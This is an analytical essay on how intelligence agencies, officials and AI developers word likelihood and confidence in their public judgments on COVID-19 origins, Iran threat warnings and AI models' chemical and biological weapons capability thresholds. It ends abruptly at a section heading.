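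Readers would also have benefited from knowing whether analysts had been free to remain undecided. James Erdman, a CIA officer who later investigated the agencies' work, testified that in November 2024 senior leaders told analysts they had to choose between the two explanations. Senator Rand Paul argued that the motive was political and that officials wanted to leave office claiming "there was nothing left to find", according to Rev's transcript, *COVID-19 Whistleblower Hearing*. CBS News reported that Burns had cited high interest among policymakers. Whatever the motive, an analyst who has to choose may pick an explanation that seems only slightly more likely than the other.

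### From "low confidence" to "confirmed"

The Associated Press kept the qualification. Its headline, which begins *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab* (Klepper, 2025), adds that the agency has "low confidence" in its own conclusion. The wording about confidence is slightly inaccurate, because an agency can stand by a finding while admitting that its evidence is poor. "Lab" is also narrower than "research-related". But the story explained that low confidence suggested deficient, inconclusive or contradictory evidence, and it reported that the CIA had no new intelligence. A reader who got past the headline would have understood the judgment fairly well.

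The Daily Mail ran the headline "CIA now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab". Science Feedback's *Did the CIA conclude that SARS-CoV-2 came from a Chinese lab?* rated this misleading, because the CIA had reached no such conclusion and still considered both origins plausible. The CIA was vague about the likelihood, but that doesn't excuse the headline, because its statement included the words "low confidence" and "plausible", which can't be read as "did".

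Senator Tom Cotton, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, fairly accurately described the CIA's judgment as a finding that a lab leak was the most plausible explanation. He then called on the United States to "make China pay for unleashing a plague on the world", which treats the explanation as proved. A spokesperson for China's embassy said the CIA's report had no credibility.

FactCheck.org's *Trump Administration Incorrectly Claims Certainty About Origin of Coronavirus* (2025) documents how the administration presented a lab leak as established fact. In late January the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called a lab leak "the confirmable truth". In April the government redirected covid.gov, a public health site, to a page presenting a lab leak as the "true origins" of COVID-19. In May the administration wrote in its budget request, which proposed cutting nearly $18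 billion from the National Institutes of Health, that a lab origin "is now confirmed by several intelligence agencies".

FactCheck.org replied that no agency had confirmed a lab origin. The CIA, the FBI and the Energy Department had each called it most likely, with low or moderate confidence, and other agencies disagreed or were undecided. FactCheck.org also argued that the scientific evidence favors an animal origin, but its correction would be right even if the virus did come from a laboratory, because the budget request misreported what the agencies had concluded.

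When asked why the administration was certain, White House spokesman Kush Desai said that several assessments had "substantiated" a lab leak. The agreement of three agencies gives that conclusion some support, and ODNI had reported in 2023 that the FBI and the Energy Department reached it for different reasons. But agencies that study much of the same reporting can share its gaps, so their agreement is weaker support than three separate discoveries would be.

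Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, went further that month, telling Congress that several agencies agreed the NIH's research had "almost certainly" caused the pandemic. Under ICD 203, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95 percent. None of the agencies has published a judgment that NIH-funded research caused the pandemic.

A year later, the CIA shortened its judgment. Responding to a Senate hearing in May 2026, CIA spokeswoman Liz Lyons said the agency had already assessed that COVID-19 "most likely originated from a lab leak" and called efforts to undermine "that conclusion" disingenuous, according to the Washington Examiner's *CIA whistleblower accuses Fauci of misleading intelligence community on COVID-19 origins* (2026).

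| Version | Origin | How likely | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA statement, January 2025 | Research-related | More likely than a natural origin | Low |
| Associated Press headline, January 2025 | A lab | Most likely | Low |
| Daily Mail headline, January 2025 | A Chinese lab | Stated as fact | Omitted |
| Budget request, May 2025 | A lab | "Confirmed" | Omitted |
| CIA spokeswoman, May 2026 | A lab leak | Most likely | Omitted |

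Reporters who changed the CIA's "more likely" to "most likely" did not change the meaning, because there are only two explanations. Leaving out the confidence level is a more serious mistake, and the CIA now makes it too. Lyons's remarks don't mention "low confidence", so checking a news story against them would not reveal that the story had left it out.

### A change of confidence nobody can interpret

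Shortly before Tulsi Gabbard left office as Director of National Intelligence in June 2026, ODNI released a Council memo dated 17 January 2025. ODNI was responding to a lawsuit by U.S. Right to Know, a nonprofit newsroom that has spent years seeking records on the pandemic's origins. The 14-page memo recorded the CIA's new position and noted that the Council and four agencies still favored a natural origin, according to the newsroom's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*.

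The memo also disclosed that new reporting had led two agencies to change their confidence levels for some judgments. ODNI blacked out the agencies' names and the reporting, so readers can't tell whether confidence rose or fell, or whether the judgments concerned an animal origin, a laboratory incident or genetic engineering. Someone who favors either an animal or a laboratory origin could cite the disclosure as support.

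ODNI may have had good reason to protect the reporting, but the Council could still have given the old and new confidence levels. In its update on health incidents the same month, it kept two dissenting agencies anonymous while telling the public what each had concluded.

According to the memo, the agencies also planned to set up a panel of outside experts for an independent study. The released text doesn't list the panel's members or show whether any were appointed.

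### Erdman's testimony and the replies

Erdman, a senior operations officer at the CIA, had spent about a year on a task force that Gabbard created to investigate and declassify contested intelligence. On 13 May 2026 he testified under subpoena to a Senate committee. The next day, the Republican senators who chaired the committee and its investigations subcommittee sent his written testimony to Ratcliffe and warned against retaliation (Paul and Johnson 2026).

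Erdman alleged that CIA managers had overruled their own specialists. By his account, eight members of a ten-person team favored a lab leak in late 2022, generally with low confidence. Managers told the team to reassess after a new intelligence report supposedly contradicted its finding. By March 2023 six of the seven technical experts still favored a lab leak, but managers changed the conclusion to "we may never precisely know the origin". Two analysts complained to the ombuds. Erdman said the agency then retaliated against analysts who had supported the lab-leak finding, and that their careers suffered.

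He separately accused Anthony Fauci, who led the infectious-disease institute at the NIH during the pandemic, of steering the agencies toward a "curated list" of scientists who favored a natural origin. He also accused the Council of settling its own position in 2021 by a five-to-one vote, with no other record of its reasoning.

The CIA called the hearing "dishonest political theater". Lyons said that Erdman had already testified behind closed doors and was appearing because of the subpoena, not "as a whistleblower in pursuit of the truth". In her quoted remarks, she didn't say whether managers rewrote the draft. Neither Fauci nor the NIH press office immediately responded to questions, according to U.S. Right to Know's *CIA whistleblower alleges COVID lab-leak findings were suppressed by agency*. ODNI did not answer the Washington Examiner's request for comment. No Democrats took part in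 the hearing.

Erdman testified under oath and gave dates and numbers that investigators could check. But much of his account of the CIA team came from unnamed whistleblowers, and he said the CIA had refused to provide documents that might explain the managers' decisions. He also told senators that he had found no "smoking gun" showing that officials agreed to a cover-up.

Even if managers did suppress the team's finding of a lab leak, mostly at low confidence, it was close to the one the CIA published in 2025. Publishing it in 2023 would have changed the number of agencies favoring a lab leak but not the quality of the evidence. Managers can reasonably question a draft when new information arrives. If they overrule most of their specialists, though, readers would learn far more from a line such as "our technical experts mostly disagree" than from "we may never precisely know". ODNI requires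 intelligence products to report significant differences between agencies, but this alleged disagreement was within one agency.

### The June 2026 documents

On 18 June, the day before she left office, Gabbard released the 67 documents listed in ODNI's *Document Index* (2026). The press release, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID* (in ODNI's *Press Releases 2026*, 2026), described the institute's research as "now widely viewed as the source" of a leak that started the pandemic. ODNI did not say who held this view or give a likelihood term or confidence level. A year and a half earlier, its own Council had still favored a natural origin.

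The most substantial new document was a May 2020 report by the Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Its analysts judged that all the conditions for an accidental release of a laboratory-modified coronavirus had existed at the Wuhan institute, but they did not conclude that such a release had happened. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* reports that they placed "equal weight" on three scenarios: a modified virus that escaped, a natural virus that escaped, and natural emergence.

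"Equal weight" is easy to misread. It could mean that each of the three scenarios has a one-in-three chance, which would give the two laboratory scenarios a combined chance of about 67 percent. It could also mean only that each scenario deserves equal attention, which implies no probability. Quoting this phrase, one newspaper could report that Livermore's analysts thought a laboratory origin twice as likely as a natural one, and another could report that they favored no scenario. ODNI's index entry mentions only the conditions for a modified virus.

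In *Tulsi Gabbard's Fauci Files Don't Prove What She Says They Prove*, DiResta (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University, compared the announcement with the documents. DiResta found that Fauci had received a briefing in June 2021, offered opinions and recommended scientists. An official then questioned whether the agencies should take such recommendations from a policymaker. In July officials considered asking Fauci to review the draft assessment but decided against it because people would see a conflict of interest. After lawmakers at a briefing accused the agencies of ignoring experts sympathetic to the lab-leak theory, another official wrote that "every expert they named was consulted".

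Gabbard also accused Fauci of lying to Congress in 2024 about contacts with intelligence agencies. DiResta checked the transcript and found that Fauci acknowledged, right after the words Gabbard quoted, that the agencies had briefed him. Business Today (2026) reported that Fauci had not publicly responded to the release by the next day.

DiResta is a severe critic of Gabbard, but U.S. Right to Know, which has repeatedly sued the same agencies for these records, also reported that the press release went further than the documents. Gabbard released the documents to support an accusation, so the fact that they don't support it counts against it. But they are only a selection, so they can't clear everyone involved, and the CIA records that Erdman said he could not obtain might show something else.

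The argument over what remains secret has continued since Gabbard left. In November 2026 Erdman, by then retired, disputed ODNI's claim that it could not release more. Kamb (2026) reported in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* that Erdman said intelligence reports on the pandemic's origins had remained readable after redaction.

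## Iran intelligence: confidence levels used to dismiss, and warnings without any

The Trump administration left out the agencies' doubts when it called a laboratory origin for COVID-19 "confirmed". A month later, in June 2025, a leak revealed a low-confidence judgment about bomb damage in Iran. The administration disliked this judgment, and officials cited the low confidence as a reason to ignore it.

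### The leaked report on bomb damage

US aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June 2025, and President Trump said the strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment facilities. Two days later, news outlets reported a leaked early assessment in which Defense Intelligence Agency analysts thought the strikes had delayed the nuclear program by only a few months.

White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt called the assessment "flat-out wrong". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed it as "preliminary" and "low-confidence" before repeating his own view of the damage, as Croucher (2026) recalls in *Scary intel drops are their own kind of dirty bomb*.

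Hegseth's terms for the report were accurate, and the agency used them too. He told reporters that the analysts had written it about a day and a half after the strikes and had not coordinated it with other agencies. They had acknowledged gaps and important assumptions, and expected to need weeks to gather enough data. Nobody from the agency had been inside the bombed sites. "Low confidence" therefore meant that the evidence was thin and the estimate might soon change a lot in either direction.

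Suppose that before the strikes an official put the chance of delaying Iran by more than a year at 60 percent. If the early report was worthless, the official should have stayed at 60 percent. If it was weak evidence, say half as likely to appear after a successful strike as after a failed one, the chance falls to:

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1) ≈ 43%

The report's weakness is not evidence in either case that the strikes succeeded. Hegseth had a good argument for waiting a few weeks, but he needed other evidence to say that the sites were destroyed.

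Other officials soon gave their own estimates:

| Date | Who | Estimate | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency | A delay of a few months | Low |
| June 2025 | John Ratcliffe, CIA director | Several key facilities destroyed, years to rebuild | None |
| June 2025 | Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency | Some enrichment possible within months | None |
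| July 2025 | Pentagon spokesman | A delay of one to two years | None |
| March 2026 | Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence | Enrichment program "obliterated", no effort to rebuild it | None |

Officials told the public to ignore the only estimate that had a confidence level, the Defense Intelligence Agency's. Ratcliffe mentioned new intelligence from a source or method that had been reliable in the past, but he gave readers no confidence level to compare with that estimate's.

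The estimates are also about different things. Grossi was talking about getting some centrifuges running again, and Ratcliffe about rebuilding whole facilities, so they could both be right. The length of a "delay" is unclear unless somebody specifies what Iran could do at the end of it, such as enrich any uranium at all, enrich as much as before, or build a bomb.

Bombs can also wreck a building without destroying what is stored in it. The Stimson Center's *Another Nuclear Security Crisis* reports that before the strikes Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which it could quickly enrich to the 90 percent needed for a bomb. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Idea of Special Operation to Seize Iran’s Uranium* reports that US and Israeli officials were still searching for this material in 2026, and that a diplomat thought it increasingly likely that Iran had moved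 at least some of it.

None of this shows whether "a few months" was right. Gabbard's statement supports the administration's account of how bad the damage was, but if Iran made no effort to rebuild, nobody has found out how long rebuilding would have taken.

### A change of aircraft in Turkey

In July 2026 Trump attended a NATO summit in Ankara. Israeli officials had warned the White House that Iran might try to kill him while he traveled on Air Force One, possibly with a shoulder-launched missile. US officials secretly moved him to another aircraft for the flight out.

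Early US news stories described the plot in Israel's warning as new and "specific", according to *Israel shared intel about 'new' Iran plot to kill Trump* (Hürriyet Daily News). A month later, *CIA had ‘low confidence’ in Iranian threat before Trump switched planes* (Strobel, Hudson and Lamothe, 2026, The Washington Post) reported that CIA analysts had not found the intelligence compelling and had told administration officials so. *US could not verify Israeli warnings of Iran plots against Trump* (Banco, 2026, Reuters) added that Turkey's agencies had no evidence for the plot either.

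"Specific" describes how detailed a report is, but readers can easily take it to mean that the report is credible. Details make a report easier to check, but each one is another thing that could be false. For example, an Iranian plan to kill the president in a missile attack at a particular summit can't be more likely than an Iranian plan to kill the president at all.

US officials were still right to change the plane. A precaution is worth taking when the chance of harm is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent:

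*p* > *C* / *L*

If losing the president would be 100,000 times as bad as the trouble of switching aircraft, switching makes sense even when the risk of losing him is one in 50,000. A US intelligence official quoted in i24NEWS's *CIA 'skeptical' of Israeli intelligence on Iranian assassination plot against Trump* (2026) reasoned similarly, saying the Secret Service had already had "three near misses with this president" and wasn't taking chances.

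A war does far more harm than a change of aircraft, so the threatened harm has to be much more likely to justify a war. Before Trump attacked Iran in February 2026, he also considered Israeli intelligence about earlier attempts on his life, according to Banco. The CIA had "low confidence" in Israeli reports of Iranian threats on several occasions during the two US offensives. It isn't clear whether those reports included the ones Trump considered, or how many officials saw the CIA's ratings.

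A spokesperson for Israel's embassy denied that Israel was using intelligence to influence US policy, and said the same critics would accuse it of hiding information if that suited them. This is a reasonable defense of passing on the warnings, because an ally that hears of a possible assassination should report it even if the source is doubtful. But the Americans who receive the warning still have to judge how good it is, and that has become harder for their agencies to do together. Banco reports that the National Intelligence Council has produced fewer assessments combining all the agencies' views, including on Iran, since the CIA, once its largest contributor, stopped working with it.

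### The dirty-bomb reports of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 CNN reported that Iran was developing plans to attack senior Trump administration officials in Washington with a dirty bomb or a chemical weapon. A dirty bomb is an ordinary explosive packed with radioactive material. It doesn't cause a nuclear explosion, and the blast is likely to kill more people than the radiation.

CNN's story, *US intel indicates Iran developing plans to potentially detonate a dirty bomb* (Lillis, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), cited seven US officials. Croucher pointed out that it contained three separate claims, which the public would mostly hear as one urgent threat:

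| Claim | What officials told CNN |
|---|---|
| Iran is considering an attack | It is planning in order to have options, and there is no evidence that it has decided to go ahead |
| Iran is preparing an attack | The plotting is "very specific" and includes locations and targets |
| Iran is able to attack | Whether it has the people in place is "a matter of debate" |

Hilotin reports in *US intelligence on a possible Iranian 'dirty bomb' plot in Washington* that officials also disagreed about intercepted Iranian messages claiming that bomb-making materials were already hidden in the United States. If the messages were true, Iran had gone well beyond drawing up options. But people sometimes boast in messages, or send false ones for others to intercept.

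Readers got no likelihood term or confidence level for any of the three claims. CNN did tell them where officials disagreed, but they still couldn't tell how large the danger was. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that Iran is seriously considering an attack, a 20 percent chance that it then decides to go ahead, and a 40 percent chance that it then has the people and materials to do it. The chance of an attempt is:

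0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 ≈ 7%

On ODNI's scale, it would be "very likely" that Iran was considering an attack and "very unlikely" that it would carry one out. The figures are invented, but an official could believe both statements. A headline about the first would frighten people who would be somewhat reassured by the second.

The government's replies didn't supply the missing numbers. White House spokesperson Lauren Bis said that "at this time there are no credible threats to the homeland" (Backus, 2026, *White House says "no credible threat" after Iran dirty bomb report*). The next day, Trump said the government was taking the possibility seriously. According to The Dispute Index's *Iran dirty bomb Washington report* (2026), homeland security secretary Markwayne Mullin called Iran's planning "aspirational", and ODNI declined to comment to CNN.

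On 18 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he didn't think there was any imminent threat to Washington (Hunnicutt and Singh, 2026, *Rubio says no imminent threat to Washington*). The same day, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee that Iranian threats to Americans at home and abroad had "substantially increased" (Reuters, 2026, *Threats from Iran have increased substantially, US intelligence director says*). But officials at that hearing played down the reported bomb plot, Thomas (2026) wrote in *US Officials Warn of Rising Iranian Plots*.

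These statements can all be true. Clayton was speaking about Iranian plotting in general, and a threat can be serious without being imminent. But Bis didn't explain what would make a threat "credible". She was contradicting the officials who spoke to CNN if she meant that Iran had no such plans, but mostly agreeing with them if she meant that Iran couldn't carry out its plans soon. Clayton's "substantially increased" gives no starting point, so it could describe a rise from 1 percent to 3 percent or from 20 percent to 60 percent.

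*Iran developing plans for possible dirty bomb or chemical attack in DC* (Lillis, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a version for local television stations, reported in its summary line that officials saw "no credible imminent threat". Bis hadn't used the word "imminent". Adding it narrowed her broad denial so that it no longer ruled out a credible threat later on.

Iran's mission to the United Nations rejected the chemical weapons allegation as "false and fabricated" but didn't directly address the dirty bomb. Iran's foreign minister dismissed the whole report as propaganda. A government would presumably deny such a plan whether or not it had one, so the denials are weak evidence that there was no plan.

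Croucher argues that the administration had reasons to emphasize the Iranian threat. The war was unpopular, and Clayton and two other senior officials were urging Congress to renew an expired surveillance law, citing a "heightened threat environment". These reasons could explain why somebody leaked the intelligence, but nobody has shown that they do, and the White House responded by playing down the danger. Iran's plotting in the United States is also well documented. In March 2026 a jury convicted a man trained by the Revolutionary Guard of trying to hire assassins there.

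### The warnings about Ukraine

The best case for publishing secret intelligence quickly comes from the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Biden administration repeatedly disclosed what it knew of Russia's plans, and Russia then invaded. Biden writes in his memoir, which Croucher cites, that he was willing to risk losing intelligence sources to convince skeptical allies. At the time of the disclosures, Jessica Brandt of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, argued that they also made it harder for Russia to justify the war with propaganda.

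The allies had good reason to be skeptical after Iraq, and for some of the claims they had only the US government's word. In early February 2022, State Department spokesman Ned Price said Russia was planning to film a staged attack as a pretext for war. When Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked to see the declassified evidence, Price said he had just delivered it. The wider warning was easier to check, because anyone could see Russian troops and equipment near the border in commercial satellite photographs.

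Some other disclosures from that period were based on much weaker intelligence. Weeks into the war, three US officials told NBC News there was no evidence that Russia had moved chemical weapons near Ukraine, although Washington had publicly said Russia might use them. One official said, "It doesn't have to be solid intelligence when we talk about it," adding that it was more important to preempt Vladimir Putin.

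That warning can't easily turn out to be wrong, because if Russia doesn't use chemical weapons, officials can say they deterred it. Officials took a real risk when they warned of an invasion, since everyone would have seen if Russian troops had gone home. Being right shows that US agencies had excellent intelligence about the invasion, but it gives readers little reason to believe the chemical weapons claim. Officials made both warnings public without saying that one was much better supported than the other.

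### Whether a warning should wait for a grade

The argument against waiting is that an attack might happen first, since a full National Intelligence Estimate normally takes three to six months. If officials kept quiet about a possible dirty bomb because they hadn't agreed on its probability, they couldn't justify their silence to the families of anyone it killed. By November, several Cabinet members had already moved to military housing because of threats from Iran or for their security more generally, a protection the public doesn't have.

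But grading a warning doesn't have to take months. The Defense Intelligence Agency rated its damage report within two days of the strikes. "Low confidence" and "we can't yet say how likely this is" are both grades, and the second is close to what Kent wanted "possible" to mean. So officials seldom have to delay a warning to grade it, and when they leave the grade out, it is usually for another reason.

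Secrecy is one reason to leave confidence levels out of a public warning. If the agencies announce high confidence that Iran has picked certain targets, Iran may look for an informant. The agencies could still publish a rough likelihood, or say only where they disagree, since neither reveals as much about a source.

Deterrence is harder to reconcile with candor. If Washington had added in 2022 that it had no evidence of chemical weapons being moved, Putin might have taken the warning less seriously. Governments do bluff enemies, sometimes for good reasons, but a public warning also reaches their own citizens and allies, who will remember the bluff when they hear the next warning. Officials who want to deter an attack but lack good evidence that one is coming can say how they would respond without making claims about the enemy's plans.

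Officials may also leave out a low rating because they expect opponents to use it against them, as Hegseth did in 2025. This fear is realistic. Croucher cites the same episode to argue for grading public warnings, although it also shows the risk of doing so. An assessment is harder to dismiss if its rating comes with a reason, especially if the analysts also say when they expect to know more. The damage report apparently included both, but most people heard only the rating.

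The case for grading warnings gets stronger as they accumulate. If officials issued many warnings like November's, each correctly giving a 7 percent chance of an attack, about 13 in 14 would not be followed by an attack. People told only that "Iran is planning a dirty bomb" would count 13 false alarms and might ignore the fourteenth warning, while those given the percentage could see that the forecasts were accurate.

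In November, officials could have written an early warning like this one in an afternoon: "Iran is very likely considering an attack in Washington. We have no evidence that it has decided to carry one out, and we disagree about whether it could. We have low confidence in these judgments because much of the information is new and unconfirmed." The wording is invented, and only people who had seen the intelligence could say whether "very likely" was right.

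The rules can't make an anonymous official give a reporter a confidence level, but the reporter can ask for one and tell readers if the official refuses. Once a story is out, the agencies can also publish their own statement with a confidence level, though ODNI declined to comment in November.

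## How AI developers and evaluators word biological-risk findings

AI developers usually publish a long report, called a system card or model card, on how they tested each major model. Its pages on biological weapons are the nearest thing in AI to a published intelligence judgment. The developer gives a conclusion and some of the scores behind it, but withholds material that could help an attacker. The developer also chooses its words in advance and puts its name to them, unlike the officials who described a dirty-bomb plot to reporters in November 2026 without an agreed text.

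### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judges them against two thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, defines both:

- *CB-1, known weapons.* The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage.
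- *CB-2, novel weapons.* The model can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind.

Both definitions combine chemical and biological weapons, as the annual threat assessment often does. A model could therefore reach CB-1 through chemistry alone.

Anthropic worded its CB-1 judgment on Mythos 5.1 three ways in one document. In the summary, it judged that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". In the main text, it wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, and that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as passing. After presenting the test scores, it concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. Reporters who read only the summary would see only the strongest version. Readers of the 2021 COVID-19 assessment similarly got different hedges from its summary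 and its main text.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 used better wording in its summary: "we treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities". Readers can see from "treat" that the company has made a decision about safeguards and may not have settled whether the model has those capabilities.

The CB-2 judgments are harder to compare over time. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The judgment therefore did not rule out significant help to a serious weapons program.

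In September Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was modestly more capable than Mythos 5 in this area but still fell short of CB-2, a judgment it held "with some uncertainty". One would expect this to be a closer call than in June, but readers can't tell from the wording whether it was.

The threshold has also changed. Anthropic put three versions of its policy into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on the updated threshold for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new definition covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts and leaves out other ways it might help. If he is right, a model could make novel weapons easier to develop in those other ways and still count as "not CB-2".

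### What "cannot rule out" means

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it called ASL-3. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model gave the degree of uplift those safeguards were meant to guard against.

Two competitors took similar steps that summer. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use a computer, as having "High" biological and chemical capability, but wrote in the system card that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for help with biological or chemical weapons. These statements show how the practice began, but they don't indicate how dangerous the companies' current models are, because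 all three companies have since released much stronger ones.

A developer writes that it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed the threshold when it considers the chance too high to go without the precautions, even if it thinks a crossing is improbable. Suppose a company applies safeguards unless it puts the chance of a crossing below 5 percent. It would use the same wording for a model with a 6 percent chance and one with a 96 percent chance, which are "very unlikely" and "almost certain" on ODNI's scale.

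The reasoning behind such a rule is sound, and it also justified moving President Trump to another aircraft on a doubtful warning. But the precaution is not a judgment about the evidence. People who want to raise an alarm mistake it for one when they report that the company admits its model helps people make weapons, and people who want to dismiss the subject make the same mistake when they reply that the company found no proof.

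The label also becomes less informative as the developer becomes more careful. If the company in the example lowered its cutoff from 5 percent to 1 percent, more of its models would carry the label even though none had become more dangerous.

When a developer gives no probability, readers sometimes supply one. *Section 2*, an outside reader's notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, puts its account of CB-1 under the heading "Threshold Likely Crossed". Anthropic later said it had "conservatively treated" its earlier models in this group as crossing. "Likely" may be a fair guess, but it presents a precaution as a probability of more than half.

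Readers also can't infer from the safeguards which threshold a model has reached. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* notes that Anthropic added protections for both kinds of weapon when it released Mythos 5, although it judged that the model had reached only one of the two thresholds. The essay suggests adding warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on which obstacles a model removes. According to the notes in *Section 2*, Anthropic has put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk assessments since February 2026.

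In its overall assessment of the risk from known weapons, Anthropic wrote in September that its safeguards make catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible". This describes the risk from the model with its safeguards in place, so the wording can stay the same while the model becomes more dangerous and the safeguards improve. The phrase could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million, over any period.

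### The key sentences, graded

The table applies the tests for intelligence judgments to four statements. The marks cover each statement, the passage around it and the reasons given with it. The words about Mythos 5.2 come from its November 2026 system card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Model | Key words | Defined claim | Likelihood | Confidence | Sources | Dissent | Reason for withholding |
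|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No "definitive evidence" of meaningful help to a novice | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" | Yes | No | "Some uncertainty" | Yes, in detail | No, but one outlying score | No |
| Opus 5.5, September 2026 | "we treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities" | Yes | No | No | In general terms | No | No |
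| Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | "highly capable of supporting literature review and computational analysis" | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Developers do best at defining their terms and describing their sources. Anthropic's account of Mythos 5.1 is far more open about its evidence than anything in the annual threat assessment. It describes who tested the model, includes the rating scales experts used, and discloses that some scores came from an earlier version with safeguards removed. It also lists the weaknesses that kept the model below CB-2, including poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

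None of the four gives a likelihood. Anthropic's "does not cross" is unqualified, like the Council's 2002 statement that Iraq "has" chemical weapons, though Anthropic softened this wording in the summary. Readers cannot tell from "some uncertainty" whether the company thinks there is a 2 percent or a 30 percent chance that it is wrong.

The nearest thing to a dissent that Anthropic published is one chemistry expert's score of 0 for Mythos 5.1, meaning the model was no more useful than textbooks or a simple web search. Two other chemistry experts rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the disagreement, but did not explain it. The expert who gave the 0 may have asked about a harder problem, used the model badly or noticed flaws in answers that impressed the others. Readers also cannot tell whether anyone inside the company argued that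 the model had crossed CB-2, which would be the equivalent of an agency's dissenting footnote in an intelligence estimate.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for what developers should report about each chemical or biological test: how it bears on a real threat, how the testers built and scored it, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, how the model and comparable people performed, and how the results affected the company's decision. It allows developers to withhold details they must keep secret, but recommends that they say when they have done this, so that readers can distinguish a withheld result from a test that nobody ran.

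### What outside evaluators attest to

An outside evaluator can tell the public how much it was allowed to see. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, did this for Claude Opus 5.5, though it evaluated the model's ability to speed up AI research, not biological risk. METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under an unpaid agreement, had access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR then approved the final text. METR warned that its work was "not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any particular threshold.

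METR earlier reviewed Anthropic's argument about the same subject. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the reviewers read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark every place where nonpublic evidence influenced their conclusions. Unlike readers of the Khashoggi assessment, readers of this review can see which conclusions depend on secret evidence and which they can check.

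Outsiders have helped Anthropic with expert testing, test design and grading in biology, but Anthropic makes the threshold judgments itself. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* is an independent assessment based on the public evidence, so its reviewers could examine whether Anthropic's conclusion follows from what it published, but not whether the unpublished material supports it.

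### A trial with published numbers

In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the other only the internet. The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed a core set of tasks.

In the group with AI models, 5.2 percent completed the set, compared with 6.6 percent in the other group. The difference was about one person, well within the range of chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though no difference was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

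A developer could accurately summarize the result as "no significant uplift", but the interval runs from a success rate about a quarter lower to one more than two and a half times as high. The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a change in its main measure, because so few people finished. If models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only about a quarter of the time.

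Readers can work this out only because the researchers published the numbers. If they had published only "no significant uplift", some readers would have concluded that the models were harmless. Readers can't draw firm conclusions from the trial about the much more capable models of December 2026, but it still shows how much a short attestation can leave out.

Most other uplift evidence comes from written tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for one laboratory procedure as those with only the internet. This finding is compatible with Hong's result, because someone can have a workable plan and still fail in the lab. But headlines of "five times" and "no significant difference" would give the public opposite impressions of the same subject.

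Developers' own trials have been small. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and found one trial, run by Anthropic, in which groups of 8 to 10 people produced written plans. It listed none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or the other three companies.

Anthropic has also used exercises in which every team has the model. In the one for Mythos 5.2, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without it. People who have just relied on a tool may be poor judges of how they would have done without it, and Anthropic's passage on the exercise describes no comparison group against which to check their estimates.

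### The threat report and its headlines

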